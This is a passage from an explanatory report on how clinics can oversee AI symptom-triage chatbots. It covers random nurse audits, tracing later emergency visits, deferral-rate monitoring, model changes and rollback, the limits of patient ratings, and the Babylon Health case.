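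In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, Ruani objects that companies have offered such chatbots to the public since 2022 without mandatory safety trials, and calls for enforceable standards like those for drugs and cars. The AI Act places separate duties on general-purpose models but does not require them to pass a medical triage test.

Osborne Clarke notes that the EU draft considers the instructions, advertising and terms of service together, and that a foreseeable use can count as intended if none of them clearly excludes it. A company that advertises its chatbot as a way to decide whether to see a doctor could not rely on a one-line disclaimer in its terms. A clinic that puts a general chatbot behind a button labelled "Check how urgent your symptoms are" has changed the product's purpose and may also take on the developer's duties under the AI Act.

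### Auditing the cases nobody sees

Once the software clears messages by itself, the main safeguard is having a nurse read a random sample of them. The nurse should do this the same day, while there is still time to help anyone the software missed.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe a random audit of 2.5% of live calls, in which reviewers rechecked every field of the forms the agent had filled in. The reviewers corrected 0.12% of fields in one period and 0.17% in another. Auditing 2.5% is probably plenty for a large company checking form fields, but it is too little for a clinic looking for missed emergencies. Suppose a service clears 3,200 messages a month and 0.5% of them, or 16, are emergencies. A 2.5% audit covers 80 messages. If the rate of missed emergencies quadrupled to 2%, the reviewers would still find none in one month out of five.

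The service could audit 300 messages a month and raise an alarm if it found five or more emergencies. At the normal rate of emergencies, a false alarm would occur about once every four and a half years. If the rate quadrupled, the audit would have a 72% chance of raising the alarm in the first month. At five minutes per message, the audit would take nurses 25 hours a month, compared with 267 hours to read every message the software cleared.

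### Tracing later emergency visits

An audit depends on the nurse's judgement, and a nurse can misread the same vague message that misled the software. The service can also use hospital records to check every month which patients went to an emergency department or were admitted to hospital within 48 hours of a less urgent disposition, and have a clinician read each of those conversations.

The raw count of visits needs to be compared with a baseline. Patients in the Medicaid study averaged four emergency visits a year, so each had about a 2% chance of a visit for any reason in a given 48 hours. At that rate, about 70 visits would be expected after 3,200 cleared messages. The random half from the partial-automation stage provides the baseline, which is a good reason to keep a small nurse-reviewed group permanently. Admissions for strokes, heart attacks and serious infections are more informative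 than visits in general.

These records miss patients who needed care but did not seek it. In the American COVID-19 study, 53% of the people the tool directed to emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to, but others may have gone to a hospital outside the system or stayed at home too long. The service should therefore add death records where the law allows and phone a small random sample of patients two days after their message.

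### Watching the deferral rate

The share of cases that the software passes to staff is easy to count every day, but a change in it can be good or bad. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the share of calls needing a transfer to a person or a review within 24 hours fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August, and present this as an improvement because errors also fell. They also give an error rate of 0.07% for the part of the system that decides on escalation. If this is a share of all calls, there were about 70 such errors and 770 escalations in every 100,000 calls. In the worst case, if every error was a missed escalation, the system would have missed one in 12 of the calls that needed a person. The company classed all of the errors as harmless, but a buyer should still ask for errors as a share of the patients who needed a person, because errors as a share of all calls will always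 look tiny.

For a service that receives 200 messages a day and normally defers 25% of them, anything between about 32 and 68 deferrals a day is ordinary variation. If the number falls outside that range, somebody should find out why. A quick test is to send the software the same few hundred old messages every night. If their scores change, the software has changed. If the scores stay the same but fewer cases are being deferred, the mix of patients has changed, perhaps because a flu outbreak has ended or another clinic has begun to use the form.

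### Changing the model and going back

Halfway through the trial, after 50 conversations, AMIE's developers switched its language model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality. The switch may have been reasonable with a physician watching every chat, but it means the safety result covers two systems with about 50 patients each, and zero stops in 50 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of nearly 6%. The ten-patient pilot had tested only the Pro version.

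A routing service should treat a new model as a new system, repeating the written tests and then running the new version silently beside the old one. This silent run is faster than the first because staff need to read only the messages on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 4% of 4,000 messages, staff have 160 to read, which takes about 13 hours. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available.

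Rolling back means returning to the last version that worked or, if there is none, sending every message to staff. Sending every message to staff requires extra people on call, because the two nurses in the earlier example cannot keep up with 200 messages a day. Somebody on every shift should be authorised to switch the software off without asking the supplier, and the team should practise switching it off.

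The patients the faulty version has already routed also need attention. If it ran for three days and cleared 160 messages a day, 480 people may have received the wrong advice. Reading all their messages would take 40 hours. The team can first run the old version on the same messages and call the patients for whom it chooses a more urgent disposition. If there are 24 of them, a nurse can read their messages in two hours. The team can do this only if the system stores the version number with every disposition.

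### Why satisfied patients are no proof

Patient ratings and complaints can miss under-triage. Someone who expected to spend the night in an emergency department is usually pleased to learn that the problem can wait, and rates the conversation before anything has gone wrong. Most of these patients will recover anyway. Those who die cannot complain, and those who become seriously ill may not connect their illness with the chatbot's advice.

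A few missed emergencies would also barely change the average patient rating. Suppose all 3,200 patients whom the software clears in a month rate it out of ten, with an average of 9. If the 16 with a missed emergency each gave it a 1, the average would fall to 8.96. Many patients also give no rating. In one of Hippocratic AI's projects, the agent contacted 1,627 people before a colonoscopy, but only 460 rated it, giving an average of 8.65.

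Relying on complaints can make a service less safe. A patient who waits six hours in an emergency department with a pulled muscle knows what went wrong and whom to blame, so over-triage is likely to draw complaints. If managers adjust the software to reduce complaints, they will mostly reduce over-triage, and missed emergencies may increase unnoticed. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest a reporting system for near misses, which are errors caught in time. A nurse who changes "self-care" to "ambulance" should be able to file such a report with one click, because that case would never produce a complaint.

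### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, a British company, offered a symptom checker that advised patients without a clinician reading each case. Brodeur and colleagues mention that this raised concerns about misdiagnosis and harm. Many of the public examples came from David Watkins, a hospital cancer specialist who began entering invented cases in 2017 and posted the results online. Some of the results appeared to show the chatbot missing signs of a heart attack.

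In February 2020, Babylon replied that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and that its own clinicians had found genuine errors in 20 of them. These figures don't give a miss rate, because Watkins picked cases that were likely to expose faults and Babylon was judging its own product. In December 2020, the MHRA wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns. By then the tool had been in public use for years, and Watkins, a doctor working alone, had done much of the visible monitoring.

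Babylon's service ended because the company ran out of money, not because of a safety ruling. Its British business went into administration in August 2023. Its Rwandan service, which had provided nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations since 2019 according to Alamoudi and colleagues, stopped the same year. A clinic that buys a routing tool should keep its own copy of every message, disposition and version number, because it may have to trace patients after the supplier has closed.
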